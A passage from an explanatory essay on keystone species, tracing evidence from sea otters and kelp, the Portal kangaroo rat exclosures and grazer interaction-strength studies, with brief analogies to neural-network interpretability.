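Kelp is a foundation species. It feeds and shelters fish and invertebrates, and it weakens waves before they reach the shore. More otters should therefore mean fewer urchins, more kelp and more of the animals that live in kelp. Ecologists call this chain of effects, from a predator through its prey to the plants that its prey eats, a trophic cascade.

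The link between urchins and kelp has direct experimental support. At Torch Bay in Alaska, which then had no otters, an ecologist removed the urchins, and within a year a heavy and varied growth of kelp appeared. In the second year a single kelp species took over, and the kelp's mass and variety declined. The link between otters and urchins is much harder to test this way, because no one would remove all the otters from an island for an experiment.

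If the chain holds, the otter's effect is far out of proportion to its biomass. Palmisano and his co-authors thought that otter densities in kelp habitat might reach 20 to 30 per square kilometre. Thirty otters of 25 kilograms each weigh 750 kilograms, or 0.75 grams per square metre. If everything else living there weighs only one kilogram per square metre, a low figure for a kelp forest, the otters' proportional abundance is 0.00075. Losing nearly all the kelp would then give a community importance of more than 1,000.

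### Amchitka, Attu and Shemya

The first systematic comparison of islands grew out of nuclear testing. The United States set off underground explosions at Amchitka, in the western Aleutians, in 1969 and 1971, and paid for research on the wildlife around the island. James Estes went there to study otters for the Atomic Energy Commission and used the work for a doctorate, according to a US Geological Survey profile. Estes et al. recalled in 2004 that few ecologists at the time looked for effects of predators on plants. But Paine and a colleague had just shown that grazing urchins could limit kelp, and Estes knew that otters ate urchins.

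In *Sea otters*, Estes and Palmisano (1974) compared Amchitka, a western Aleutian island with a dense otter population, with Attu and Shemya, further west, which had no otters. In a report on the same research programme, Palmisano and his co-authors described extensive kelp beds at Amchitka, where urchins were small, sparse and confined to places otters could not easily reach. On the islands without otters, urchins were large and abundant, and the kelp communities below the tide line had disappeared.

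The shore above differed too. Where kelp grew offshore, the water was calmer and dropped more sediment on the rock, and barnacles, mussels and some chitons were scarce. Predatory snails and starfish were smaller there and usually less common, because they had less to eat. Where the kelp had disappeared, barnacles and mussels covered the shore.

Otters therefore raised the number of species in one habitat and lowered it in another. Palmisano and colleagues expected more kinds of fish, invertebrates and even birds and mammals where there was kelp, but fewer of the seaweeds and invertebrates typical of wave-beaten rock. They also suggested that bald eagles and harbour seals might depend indirectly on otters for food. The ochre star differs from the otter because it eats a foundation species, the mussel, while the otter eats urchins, which destroy kelp, another foundation species. When the species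 that live among mussels and kelp are counted, the ochre star lowers diversity instead of raising it, and the otter's benefit to diversity is larger.

As evidence of cause, the 1974 comparison was limited by the number of islands. Attu and Shemya belong to the same small group, a few hundred kilometres from Amchitka, so the study came close to comparing one place with another. The two places could differ in currents, in the supply of young urchins or in the shape of the seafloor. A large contrast does not rule these out, because a difference in the supply of urchins could also be large. (Comparing a neural network's output on texts where a feature is active with its output on texts where it is inactive has the same weakness, since the texts differ in other ways. Ablation changes the feature and keeps the text the same.)

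Further evidence came from comparing depths within islands. In 1978 Estes and two co-authors reported in *Sea otter predation and community organization in the western Aleutian Island, Alaska* that urchins were larger and more abundant in deeper water, where otters have more trouble reaching them, and that seaweeds grew most thickly in the shallows, where otters hunt most efficiently. Differences between islands cannot explain this gradient. However, less light reaches deep water, so seaweeds would grow less there even without urchins. The distribution of urchins is therefore better evidence for the otter's effect than that of seaweeds.

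### The otter decline of the 1990s

Aleutian otters then began to disappear again, this time while ecologists were studying them. *Killer Whale Predation on Sea Otters Linking Oceanic and Nearshore Ecosystems* (Estes, Tinker and colleagues, 1998) combined repeated counts of otters at several islands with surveys of the seafloor at one of them, Adak. Otter numbers fell by about 25 per cent a year during the 1990s, a rate that leaves less than a fifth of a population after six years. At Adak, between 1987 and 1997, urchin biomass rose about eightfold and kelp density fell by a factor of about 12. The share of kelp tissue that grazers removed each day rose from about 1 per cent to nearly half.

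These surveys answered the main objection to the 1974 comparison. Adak's currents and seafloor were much the same in 1997 as in 1987, so a permanent difference between islands could not account for the change. The kelp also disappeared after the otters declined and the urchins multiplied, as the hypothesis predicted. Something else that changed during the same decade could still have harmed the kelp directly.

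This is why the cause of the otter decline matters. Warm water or pollution could kill otters and damage kelp at the same time, just as the marine heatwave may have harmed both starfish and kelp when starfish wasting disease struck. Killer whales eat neither kelp nor urchins, so if they caused the decline, it came much closer to removing only the otters.

The case for killer whales rests on several indirect findings. The 1998 paper reported no sign of the reproductive failure or mass of carcasses that would point to starvation or disease, and the decline covered too wide an area for migration to explain it. The most persuasive comparison was between two sites at Adak. Otter numbers held steady in Clam Lagoon, which killer whales could not easily enter, but fell by roughly three-quarters in neighbouring Kuluk Bay, which was open to the sea. The paper also estimated that fewer than four killer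 whales eating nothing but otters could have killed the roughly 40,000 animals lost, which made the idea more credible.

Estes had been sceptical. He told the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute that in several decades around otters he had never seen a killer whale eat one. But his team had noticed killer whales unusually close to the beach. Populations of harbour seals and Steller sea lions, the whales' more usual prey, were also collapsing at the time, so hungry whales may have switched to otters.

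The comparison covers only two places, Kuluk Bay and Clam Lagoon, and few people had witnessed a killer whale attack an otter. Kuker and Barrett-Lennard argued in a 2010 review that the evidence was too weak to rule out other explanations, such as disease or contaminants. Killer whales remain the best-supported cause, mainly because otters fared much better where whales could not reach them, but why the whales began hunting otters is less certain. The conclusion about kelp does not require settling either question, as long as whatever killed the otters did not also strongly affect urchins or kelp. None of the other proposed causes obviously explains an eightfold rise in urchins directly.

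### Aleutian reefs without otters

The decline did not reverse. A project description at BCO-DMO, a repository for oceanographic data, calls the otter "ecologically extinct" across the Aleutians. In *The Ecology of Extinctions in Kelp Forest Communities*, Estes, Duggins and Rathbun had distinguished this condition from global and local extinction. An ecologically extinct species is still present, but too scarce to have much effect on the others. The decline can therefore be treated much like a removal experiment, even though a few otters survive.

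The project's researchers, among them Estes and Brenda Konar, planned to return to 20 islands where they had long records. Surveys over three decades have since found another effect of the loss. While otters were common, urchin populations were similar across the archipelago, with few large urchins. After the otters had gone, physical conditions had more influence, and urchins differed more between island groups. Otters had masked the effects of those conditions by eating the urchins that would otherwise have grown large.

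*Marine deforestation leads to widespread loss of ecosystem function* (2020) describes the Aleutian kelp forests as in critical condition, with fewer plants and less photosynthesis and respiration on the seafloor. It was uncertain whether they would recover. Konar, who began diving there in the 1990s, remembered kelp forests that went on for miles and now sees "carpets of sea urchins everywhere", according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Without otter predation, sea urchins decimate Aleutian reefs*.

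Urchins there have also started to eat the reef, which slow-growing algae with limestone skeletons built over centuries. Climate change has made the damage worse. The apparent effect of removing a species can depend on how long it has been gone. A survey a few years after the otters disappeared would have recorded the loss of kelp but missed most of the loss of reef, which cannot regrow in a year or two as kelp can.

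### How much of the coast fits the pattern

The Aleutians are only one part of the otter's former range, which ran down the coast to Mexico. The ecologist Michael Foster objected that others had generalized findings from a few sites to the whole range. In *Organization of macroalgal assemblages in the Northeast Pacific* (1990), he argued for judging an ecological process by the proportion of coast on which it operates rather than by the number of papers that report it, because ecologists do not choose their study sites at random.

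Foster and David Schiel had tabulated every known survey of urchins and seaweeds at Californian sites that were then outside the otter's range. If losing otters generally led to barrens, most of these sites should have been barren. Only 19 of the 224 (8 per cent) were. Adding the sites where bare patches 20 to 50 metres across alternated with kelp still left the share below 20 per cent. Foster thought the supply of young urchins and young kelp, disease, and the physical character of each site probably mattered too.

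His figures seriously weaken the claim that otters are necessary for kelp. They cannot show whether otters make kelp more secure, because every site in the tally lacked otters. The tally drew on all known surveys, which made it much broader than a comparison of three islands, but it was not a random sample of the coast. Paul Dayton had suggested in 1984 that other predators might have compensated for the absence of otters in southern California by taking over their role. Foster was unconvinced because the evidence came from three sites in a single kelp forest.

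Estes and David Duggins answered this question for Alaska in their 1995 paper *Sea Otters and Kelp Forests in Alaska*. They chose 153 sites at random across five locations with otters and four without, and at each site counted urchins and kelp in 20 randomly placed frames. When kelp density was plotted against urchin biomass, the sites with otters did not overlap with those without in southeast Alaska, and overlapped only a little in the Aleutians.

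Random sampling removed the suspicion that the researchers had picked convenient sites. It did less to rule out the effects of other differences between locations, because otters were present or absent across whole locations, and the divers compared only nine, however many frames they counted in each. Nine locations in two regions are still much better evidence than three islands. The Alaskan and Californian findings are also compatible, because otters can determine whether a site in Alaska is kelp forest or urchin barren while most Californian kelp survives without them.

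Urchins can live alongside kelp without destroying it, partly because they can eat pieces that break off. Charles Harrold and Daniel Reed studied this in 1985 at San Nicolas Island, off southern California. Urchins stayed in their shelters where kelp was plentiful, eating the broken pieces that drifted down to them, but came out to graze across the rock where drifting kelp was scarce. The same number of urchins could therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how much drifting kelp reached them.

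A diver who counted urchins in a healthy forest could easily overestimate the harm they were doing, and could predict little from the count about what would happen if food ran short. Drifting kelp feeds the urchins, which protects the living kelp from grazing. But once a storm or a warm spell thins the forest, less kelp drifts down, more urchins come out to graze, and the remaining kelp thins faster. *Multiple resiliency metrics reveal complementary drivers of ecosystem persistence*, a 2024 modelling study, found that the urchins' preference for drifting kelp was the main driver of a modelled forest's resilience by each of several measures.

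Kelp can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with grazing. *A 'Generational Disaster' Unfolds in San Diego Kelp Forests* (Monroe, 2026) reported in December 2026 that El Niño conditions were devastating kelp that was already fragile. Comparing that coast with a colder one that has otters would make losses caused by warm water look like an effect of missing otters.

### Adding otters back

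If removing otters turns kelp forest into urchin barren, the forest should grow back when otters return. A return is easier to study than the original removal because people can choose where and when to release the otters and survey the seafloor first. If the kelp does recover, it is also less likely that some unrelated feature of the place caused the barren.

Wildlife agencies moved several hundred otters to southeast Alaska in the late 1960s. In *Southeast Alaskan kelp forests*, Gorra, Garcia and colleagues (2022) used surveys spanning three decades to track what happened as the otters spread. Across the region, urchin biomass per unit area of seafloor fell by 99 per cent, and kelp density rose by more than 99 per cent.

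People later hunted otters heavily in one part of the region, and otter numbers there dropped by about 70 per cent. Urchins increased again and kelp declined. Southeast Alaska is an especially informative case because the community changed one way when otters arrived and began to change back when some of them were lost. A long-term climate trend would not easily produce both changes, particularly as the second was local. The hunters did not choose their locations at random, but they had no obvious reason to choose places where kelp was about to fail.

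Biologists also returned otters to the west coast of Vancouver Island, releasing 89 between 1969 and 1972. Watson and Estes (2011), in *Stability, resilience, and phase shifts in rocky subtidal communities*, sampled the seafloor there over 23 years. Some areas had otters throughout, some never had them, and some gained them during the study. The first two groups served as controls for the third. Neither the 1974 Aleutian comparison nor the Adak surveys had such controls for the kelp. The presence or absence of otters strongly predicted whether a site was rich in urchins or in seaweed.

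Otters had a less clear-cut effect at San Nicolas Island, where Harrold and Reed had watched urchins feed. Between 1987 and 1990 the US Fish and Wildlife Service moved about 140 otters there, and most soon left or died. Langendorf, Estes and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and context-dependent keystone species effects in kelp forests*, compared 30 years of records from the island with 30 years from Vancouver Island. Off Vancouver Island, arriving otters quickly depleted the urchins, and the kelp recovered. At San Nicolas, otters, urchins and kelp coexisted for years at moderate densities.

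Langendorf and his co-authors compared the sites using a model that let the strength of each interaction change as the community changed. Vancouver Island had a burst of very strong predation on urchins soon after otters arrived, and San Nicolas did not. Average interaction strengths did not explain the difference between the sites, because the effects of otters on urchins and of urchins on kelp were, on average, no stronger in the north.

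An average can hide such a burst. Otters that eat urchins quickly for two years and slowly afterwards may have the same average effect as otters that eat at a steady rate, but only the early burst may reduce urchin numbers enough for young kelp to get established. At San Nicolas, longer chains of effects through competing species also weakened the otters' influence. These interaction strengths are estimates from a model fitted to counts, so they depend on the model including the right interactions. If they are correct, a single per-unit effect for the otter would predict the outcome poorly even at a site where it was measured accurately.

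### Monterey, where otters were present all along

In Monterey Bay, California, otters had recovered before the kelp declined. When the marine heatwave reached the coast in 2014, kelp growth slowed. Less kelp drifted into reef crevices, and urchins came out to look for food, according to UC Santa Cruz. Wasting disease had removed the sunflower stars that might have attacked them. Along the northern California coast, which has no otters, more than 80 per cent of the historic kelp cover disappeared. The urchin outbreak around Monterey was less severe but still left urchin barrens among the surviving patches of kelp.

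Joshua Smith of UC Santa Cruz and colleagues studied what the otters did next. The otters ate about three times as many urchins as before 2014, and their numbers grew, partly because they also had more mussels to eat. But the barrens remained, because the otters hunted urchins mostly in the surviving kelp, where the urchins were well fed. Urchins in the barrens were starving and had too little inside their shells to be worth a dive.

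As a result, otters protected the remaining kelp without restoring what had gone. NSF's *Sea otters keep remaining California kelp forests alive* describes the result as a patchwork of forest and barren. Urchins can survive for years with very little food, so a barren may last long after the heat that started it, and otters looking for nutritious prey have little reason to eat the starved urchins there. Otters ate more urchins overall, but where they ate them mattered more to the kelp's recovery.

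Unlike at Monterey, returning otters did clear barrens at Vancouver Island and in southeast Alaska. Ecologists cannot yet fully explain the difference. Urchins in the northern barrens may have held enough food to be worth eating, perhaps because they were large. The Monterey otters could also choose better-fed urchins nearby. Either way, the Monterey result means that a predator's ability to keep a community in one state is poor evidence that it can bring the community back from another, which can be tested only when the predator returns.

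The mussels at Mukkaw Bay persisted because of their size, whereas a starved urchin is protected only by how little an otter would gain from eating it. If the urchin found food again, it could become worth eating.

Restoration projects in northern California try to get around the problem by removing urchins or planting kelp. According to the 2024 modelling study, these measures change the number of urchins or the amount of kelp at one moment, but not the underlying rates of growth and death. If divers had to keep removing urchins to raise their death rate, the forest would depend on continued human effort. An established otter population raises that death rate without divers, though evidence from Monterey suggests it may do so mainly where kelp has survived.

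Over a longer period, otters do seem to have helped Californian kelp. ECO Magazine's *Sea Otters Helped Prevent Widespread California Kelp Forest Declines* summarises a study that compared kelp maps from the early 1910s with surveys from about a century later. Kelp cover fell by more than half in the north and south but grew by more than half along the central coast, where otters had recovered. Otter density was the strongest predictor of change in the researchers' model, and extreme heat also played a part. This study, too, compares places that differ in water temperature and other conditions as well as in otters.

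It also covers a different period from Foster's tally. At the time of those surveys, sunflower stars were still eating urchins along the coast, and areas without otters were seldom barrens. By the time of the heatwave, northern California had lost both predators. Otters may therefore have become more important there after 2013, even though none had lived there for generations.

Oregon may provide the next test. Biologists released otters there in the early 1970s, but the population died out within about a decade. OPB's *Elakha Alliance, Oregon Coast Aquarium join Seattle groups to study Oregon seafloor* (September 2026) reported that aquariums in Newport and Seattle and two conservation groups had begun a three-year study of what a lasting return would require. If a release follows, the study's surveys could provide a record of the seafloor before the otters arrived, which Estes and Palmisano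 lacked for the Aleutians.

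## Kangaroo rats: slow effects and replacement

In 1977, James Brown and his colleagues began an experiment in the desert near Portal, Arizona, that has continued for more than four decades. They shut kangaroo rats, which are seed-eating rodents, out of randomly chosen plots, whereas nobody chose which Aleutian islands would lose their otters. The strong effects on the vegetation took more than ten years to appear. Then a mouse species new to the site arrived and took over much of the missing seed-eating, but about 15 years later it largely stopped doing so.

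### Fences with gates of different sizes

The site has 24 plots, each 50 metres square. A wire-mesh fence about half a metre high surrounds each plot and extends 20 centimetres underground to stop animals burrowing beneath it. The size of the gates in the fence determines which rodents can enter. Control plots have gates of 3.7 by 5.7 centimetres, which admit every species. Kangaroo rat exclosures have gates of 1.9 by 1.9 centimetres, which admit mice but not kangaroo rats. A third type of plot has no gates and excludes all rodents. Bledsoe and Ernest (2019), in *Temporal changes in species composition affect a ubiquitous species’ use of habitat*, count ten controls, eight kangaroo rat exclosures and six plots without rodents. Because the controls have fences too, the fence cannot explain a difference between them and the exclosures.

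Once a month, close to the new moon, researchers set 49 traps in each plot and identify and weigh the rodents they catch. If they find a kangaroo rat in an exclosure, they release it at least a quarter of a mile away. They also count the plants in 16 small permanent squares per plot, usually after the winter and summer rains. Until 2009 they counted ants, which eat many of the same seeds as the rodents.

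A large rodent eats more than a small one, so the researchers use the weight of each animal they catch to estimate its energy use. Diaz and Ernest (2022), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, estimate the metabolic rate of an animal weighing m grams as 5.69 × m^0.75 and add up the rates for each plot. Under this formula, doubling an animal's weight raises its estimated energy use by about 70 per cent.

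Rodent counts alone would have been misleading at this site. The average weight of a rodent there fell from about 80 grams to 30 after 1977 as smaller species replaced larger ones, according to Ernest, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Zero Sum, the Niche, and Metacommunities*. By the formula, a 30-gram animal uses a little under half as much energy as an 80-gram one. The number of rodents almost doubled over the same period, and their combined energy use showed no long-term trend.

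### Grass after twelve years

In 1990 Brown and Edward Heske reported that after twelve years without kangaroo rats, tall annual and perennial grasses on the exclosures were about three times as dense as before, and rodents typical of dry grassland had moved in. The desert shrubland there was turning into grassland. Power and colleagues add that the funding had ended before these effects appeared, and that the discovery owed much to the researchers' interest and persistence.

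In a related analysis of the years to 1990, Heske, Brown and Guo identified two grasses that had increased, the annual *Aristida adscensionis* and the perennial *Eragrostis lehmanniana*. They suggested that kangaroo rats hold these grasses back by eating large seeds and disturbing the soil. Broad-leaved summer annuals, however, were more diverse where kangaroo rats were present.

The site as a whole was changing in the opposite direction. Shrubs became about three times as dense after 1977 while grasses declined, probably because of a long-term change in rainfall, according to Ernest and colleagues. Simply comparing the exclosures before and after the removal would have mixed this trend with the effect of losing kangaroo rats. The researchers could separate the two because the control plots had the same weather.

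Power and colleagues suggest that indirect effects often appear sooner in water than on land, partly because aquatic plants and algae replace themselves faster. Paine could see a shore change within months, but a three-year study at Portal, about the typical length for ecological fieldwork, would have missed the change in the grass.

The result may also depend on location. Portal lies where desert scrub gives way to grassland, so a small change can shift the vegetation toward either one. Power and colleagues list the kangaroo rat among species that may be keystones only under certain conditions, in this case near that boundary.

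### Three species behind one fence

Three species of kangaroo rat lived at the site when the experiment began: the large banner-tailed and the smaller Merriam's and Ord's. The exclosures shut out all three, so the grass result shows that they form a keystone group but not whether any one of them is a keystone species. One species might cause nearly all of the effect, or each might contribute a part. They might also be interchangeable, so that losing any one would have little effect as long as the others remained.

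Removing one species at a time would show whether a single species was responsible. But if the three were interchangeable, each removal would have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that kangaroo rats did not matter. Testing whether they are interchangeable requires removing them in pairs as well. With three species there are eight combinations to compare, from all present to all absent. Four plots for each combination would take 32 plots, eight more than the site has. The number of combinations doubles with every added species, so ten species would need 1,024. Power and colleagues call the number of treatments prohibitive in most cases, and recommend combining a few removals with statistical models of how the remaining species affect one another.

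The Portal researchers ran part of such a test. Some plots had gates of 2.6 by 3.0 centimetres, which kept out only the banner-tailed kangaroo rat. That species died out at the site in the late 1990s, and in 2004 the researchers turned these plots into controls. After the species disappeared, the difference between controls and exclosures in the main experiment reflected the absence of two kangaroo rat species rather than three.

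Merriam's and Ord's kangaroo rats are similar in size, so a gate is unlikely to keep one out while letting the other through. Researchers would have to trap the animals, remove one species, release the other, and keep doing so for years.

Some evidence narrows down which species affect the grass. *Mechanisms for the keystone status of kangaroo rats* reports that Ord's kangaroo rats cut and eat the shoots of three Chihuahuan Desert grasses. Cut shoots were common where fences kept out only large kangaroo rats or rabbits, but absent where fences kept out medium-sized kangaroo rats. This points to the medium-sized species, Ord's and Merriam's, as the grass cutters. It does not distinguish between the two, or show how much cutting affected the spread of grass compared with seed-eating or digging.

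### A replacement from 15 kilometres away

Removing kangaroo rats left a large supply of seeds for the smaller rodents. For nearly two decades, more of these rodents, and more species of them, lived on the exclosures than on the controls, but on average they used only 14 per cent of the energy that the kangaroo rats would have used.

In 1995 Bailey's pocket mouse, *Chaetodipus baileyi*, reached the site. It is about the size of the smaller kangaroo rats, but *Rodents*, a guide to the species at Portal, describes it as a weaker competitor that lived almost entirely on the exclosures. By 1999 this one species was using nearly 80 per cent as much energy there as kangaroo rats used on the controls. Ernest and Brown concluded in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization* (2001) that it had compensated almost completely for the missing kangaroo rats.

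The 18-year delay was probably due more to the pocket mouse's distance from the site than to conditions on the plots. According to museum records, its nearest known habitat was about 15 kilometres away, and the species was not common in the region. If a population had lived next to the site in 1977, pocket mice might have filled the exclosures within a few years. Until 1995, the experiment could show only that none of the rodents already present was able to replace the kangaroo rats.

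The replacement was incomplete in other respects. Bledsoe and Ernest followed a smaller relative, the desert pocket mouse, which had been more common on the exclosures than on the controls. After Bailey's pocket mouse took over the exclosures, the desert pocket mouse became more common on the controls. Total rodent energy use on the exclosures had risen to more than 80 per cent of that on the controls, but the two kinds of plot still supported different mixtures of species.

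### The replacement declines

Diaz and Ernest followed the experiment until January 2020. They measured compensation as

c = (S_E − S_C) / K_C

where S_E is the energy used by small seed-eating rodents on the exclosures, S_C is the energy they use on the controls, and K_C is the energy used by kangaroo rats on the controls. The subtraction matters because small rodents also live alongside kangaroo rats, and only their extra consumption on the exclosures counts as replacement. If c is 0, nothing has replaced the kangaroo rats. If it is 1, the replacement is complete.

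| Period | Kangaroo rats' share of rodent energy use on controls | Compensation on exclosures | Rodent energy use on exclosures, as a share of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997, before the pocket mouse was established | 92% | 18% | 30% |
| 1997–2010, pocket mouse abundant | about 70% | 58% | 71% |
| 2010–2020, after its decline | about 70% | 28% | 50% |

The 58 per cent average is well below the "almost complete" replacement reported in 2001. The earlier paper covered a time near the height of the pocket mouse's success, while the average covers 13 years. The 1999 figure of nearly 80 per cent also counted everything the pocket mouse ate, without subtracting what small rodents ate on the control plots.

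Around 2010 the pocket mouse became scarce across the site. Its share of rodent energy use on the exclosures fell from 72 to 26 per cent, and no other small species increased enough to compensate. The decline followed a period of poor plant growth, and two long droughts came in the next decade. Diaz and Ernest suggest that Portal suited the species only under favourable conditions, but the immediate cause of the decline is uncertain. The pocket mouse was still present after 2010, so a species list for the exclosures would not have shown that the replacement had failed.

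Compensation in the last decade was not significantly higher than before the pocket mouse came, yet the exclosures were closer to the controls than they had been then. The reason lies on the control plots. If k is the kangaroo rats' share of energy use there, the total effect of removing them on rodent energy use is

total effect = k × (1 − c)

because removal takes away the share k and the other rodents restore a fraction c of it. For 2010–2020 this gives 0.70 × 0.72, or 0.50, which matches the table. For 1997–2010 it gives 0.70 × 0.42, or 0.29, which also matches. The first period comes out at 0.75, a little above the measured 0.70, since averages taken over many months do not multiply exactly. Kangaroo rats had become a smaller part of the rodent community as shrubs spread, so there was less to lose by removing them.

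The share k also shows that whether kangaroo rats count as a keystone group depends on the community considered. Before 1997, they accounted for 92 per cent of rodent energy use, and removing them cut that use by 70 per cent. Among the rodents they were a dominant group, with an effect no larger than their share. They are a keystone group only in the wider community, where they weigh very little compared with the shrubs and grasses, yet removing them tripled the density of tall grass.

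In March 2015 the researchers switched the treatments on half of the plots. Three kangaroo rat exclosures became controls, which let kangaroo rats back in, and some former controls became exclosures. Such a switch can test whether a community returns to its old state when the missing species does, a question also raised by the surviving urchin barrens at Monterey. Diaz and Ernest left the switched plots out of their analysis, so the figures for 2010–2020 reflect only the continued absence of kangaroo rats.

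### One plot at three dates

Suppose a researcher compares a single exclosure, fenced in 1977, with a control after one year, twelve years and 25 years. The energy figures below are averages for the periods that include the later visits.

| Visit | Effect on rodent energy use | Effect on vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, after 1 year | Large: small rodents replace little of the loss | Strong effect not yet visible |
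| 1989, after 12 years | Large: about 70% lower than on controls | Large: tall grass about three times as dense |
| 2002, after 25 years | Moderate: about 29% lower | Probably small |

The last entry is the least certain. Bledsoe and Ernest write that recent studies had found only minimal effects of the treatment on the plants. The pocket mouse, which was eating seeds on the exclosures by then, may be one reason. Shrubs had also spread over the whole site, and a study of the entire plant community could find little difference even if a few tall grasses still benefited. We can't tell from the rodent figures which explanation is right.

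The first visit would show roughly how much less the rodents were eating, but would miss the change in the grass. Early measurements help predict the immediate consequences of losing a species, such as which animals gain food, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether the species can be spared, because effects that depend on plants growing and dying have not had time to develop.

The visit after twelve years comes closest to measuring community importance, including indirect effects, because the grass had responded by then and no good replacement for the kangaroo rats had arrived. It is the most informative of the three visits for judging whether kangaroo rats are a keystone group, or what might happen if they vanished from similar land with no substitute nearby.

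By the third visit the researcher would be measuring how much the place still lacked after other species had adjusted. Someone forecasting seed consumption on land that already has Bailey's pocket mouse would want that figure. It would badly understate what kangaroo rats were doing where they remained, since they still accounted for about 70 per cent of rodent energy use on the controls. (Some attention heads, components of language models, similarly take over when a researcher switches others off.)

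The result changed again after 25 years. A researcher who stopped in 2009 could have reported that losing kangaroo rats lowered rodent energy use by about 29 per cent in the long run, but the reduction averaged 50 per cent over the following decade.

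## Measuring each species in turn: how often does abundance mislead?

The ochre star, the sea otter and the kangaroo rats became famous because removing them changed so much. We cannot tell from these cases how common such species are, because removals that change nothing attract little notice. In his first experiment, Paine kept only the ochre star out of the plot at Mukkaw Bay, so he did not compare its effect with those of its neighbours. He wrote in 1969 that changes in other predators would have no comparable effect, but Cottee-Jones and Whittaker point out that he was relying on what he called "indirect evidence". To learn how often abundance misleads, ecologists have to choose a group of species in advance and measure each one's effect.

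### Seven grazers on young kelp

Paine did this for seven invertebrates that graze on young kelp on rocky shores, and published the results in 1992. He stocked enclosures with known numbers of one species and compared the young kelp there with the kelp that grew without grazers. The measurements came eight months after the start. Power and colleagues give his formula for the effect of one individual:

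interaction strength = ((tN − tD) / tD) × (1/n)

Here tN is the amount of young kelp with the grazer present, tD is the amount without it, and n is the number of grazers in the enclosure. A value of −0.1 means each grazer reduced the kelp by a tenth of the amount that grew without it. A positive value means more kelp grew with the grazer than without it, which could happen if the animal mainly ate the kelp's competitors. Most of the seven species had effects close to zero, and a few had strong ones.

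Power and colleagues built their community importance index partly on Paine's, but they divide by the species' share of biomass rather than by the number of individuals. They also measure the change against the community with the species present, whereas Paine measured it against the kelp without grazers. Suppose 100 young plants survive without grazers and 20 survive with them. Before dividing by abundance, Paine's change is −80/100, or −0.8, and theirs is −80/20, or −4. If a hungrier grazer leaves a single plant, Paine's figure becomes −0.99 and theirs becomes −99. Strong consumers that score similarly on Paine's index can therefore score very differently on theirs.

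Community importance should also ideally be measured in a largely intact community, but Paine's enclosures held almost nothing but one kelp species, the strongest competitor. This simpler setting removes much of the noise of a real shore, but a grazer with only kelp to eat may do more damage to it than one with a choice of food.

### One mantid and many kinds of prey

Ecologists often cite a second experiment alongside Paine's. Fagan and Hurd (1994), in *Hatch Density Variation of a Generalist Arthropod Predator*, released young praying mantids into plots in an old field, at densities within the range that hatch from a single egg mass, and counted the other insects and their relatives. Each mantid had a weak effect on most groups, except for a group of plant-eating bugs that became more common where there were mantids. This increase was indirect, since mantids are not a food source for the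 bugs, and it was as large as any of the direct reductions.

Fagan and Hurd's results look like Paine's on a graph, with many values near zero and a few far from it. But Paine measured the effects of seven species on one kind of prey, so only his design can show which members of a group matter most. Fagan and Hurd measured the effects of one species, a mantid, on more than a dozen orders and families, which shows how unevenly a single predator can affect the species around it.

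It also shows a problem with measuring effects per individual. More mantids starved in the denser plots, until all the plots held about the same number. Dividing the final effect by the number released would make a mantid from a crowded plot seem to have done less than one from a sparse plot, even if the survivors hunted in the same way.

Neither experiment shows whether abundance is a good guide to a species' total effect, which depends on both the effect of each individual and the number of individuals. If individuals of every grazer species had the same effect, ranking the species by abundance would also rank them by total effect. When individual effects differ widely, two equally common species can have very different total effects, though a large enough difference in abundance can still outweigh a difference in individual effect. Answering the question requires measuring both abundance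 and individual effect for every species in the group.

### Forty-five grazers in the kelp forest

Sala and Graham (2002), in *Community-wide distribution of predator–prey interaction strength in kelp forests*, assembled both figures for animals that eat microscopic young giant kelp in California. They grew the kelp on microscope slides, put the slides into aquaria with one of eight herbivore species or with none, and counted the surviving plants each week for three weeks. One animal removed between 0.06 and 1.5 per cent of the young kelp on a square metre per day. Heavier animals removed more, up to a limit:

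daily effect of one animal = 1.38% × w / (4.23 + w)

where w is the animal's weight in grams. An animal of 4.23 grams has half the maximum effect, and beyond about 50 grams extra weight adds very little. Sala and Graham suggest that the mouthparts of large grazers are too coarse to pick up microscopic plants efficiently. They used the curve to predict the effects of 37 more species from their weights.

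The 45 species fell into two clusters. Individual effects were mostly below 0.1 per cent for small crustaceans and between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent for snails and urchins. Strong grazers were about as common as weak ones, which contradicts the pattern of many weak species and a few strong ones. This contradiction is less firm than it looks because Sala and Graham included only species likely to eat young kelp, leaving out animals with no effect or a positive one. They also calculated most of their values from the curve, so those values necessarily lie on it. *Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* examines this kind of bias, where the method of measuring interactions affects how unequal they appear.

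Sala and Graham also had estimates of field density for 40 of the species, and they multiplied these by the individual effects to get total effects. The table gives some of the results. Its weight column, calculated from their figures, is each species' density multiplied by its average body weight.

| Grazer | Effect of one animal (% of young kelp per day) | Animals per m² | Weight per m² | Total effect (% per day) |
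|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turban snail *Tegula eiseni* | 0.90 | 21.9 | 166 g | 19.7 |
| Purple urchin | 1.32 | 1.46 | 78 g | 1.9 |
| Small amphipods, many species together | 0.03 | 22.1 | 1.8 g | 0.66 |
| Wavy turban snail | 1.54 | 0.18 | 20 g | 0.28 |
| Red urchin | 1.41 | 0.014 | 1.7 g | 0.02 |

Ranking by individual effect would put the wavy turban snail first, though it accounts for only 1 per cent of the grazing by all species combined. Ranking by head count would put the amphipods level with *Tegula eiseni*, which has 30 times their effect. Ranking by weight works much better. It picks out the three species with the largest total effects, in the right order. *Tegula eiseni* makes up about half of the grazers' combined weight and does about two-thirds of the grazing, so it is much closer to a dominant species than to a keystone. (A feature in a neural network also has an effect per firing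 and a firing frequency, and a ranking by either one alone can fail in the same way.)

This comparison unfairly favours weight, however, because Sala and Graham predicted most of the individual effects from body weight, and *Tegula eiseni* was not among the eight species they tested. The density figures come from different times and places, so the table does not describe any actual forest. Densities can also change enormously. The white urchin *Lytechinus anamesus* has almost no effect at its usual density of 0.003 per square metre, but other researchers had found 60 per square metre in parts of one Californian forest. At that density it would remove 34 per cent of the young kelp a day. Anyone trying to explain the loss of kelp there would need the urchin's local abundance, because its average abundance would mislead them.

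Which of the two urchins has the larger effect depends on whether one divides by individuals or by biomass. One red urchin eats slightly more young kelp than one purple urchin. But a kilogram of purple urchins removes 24.8 per cent of the young kelp a day and a kilogram of red urchins 11.8 per cent, because purple urchins are smaller and a kilogram contains more of them.

### Where common species matter most

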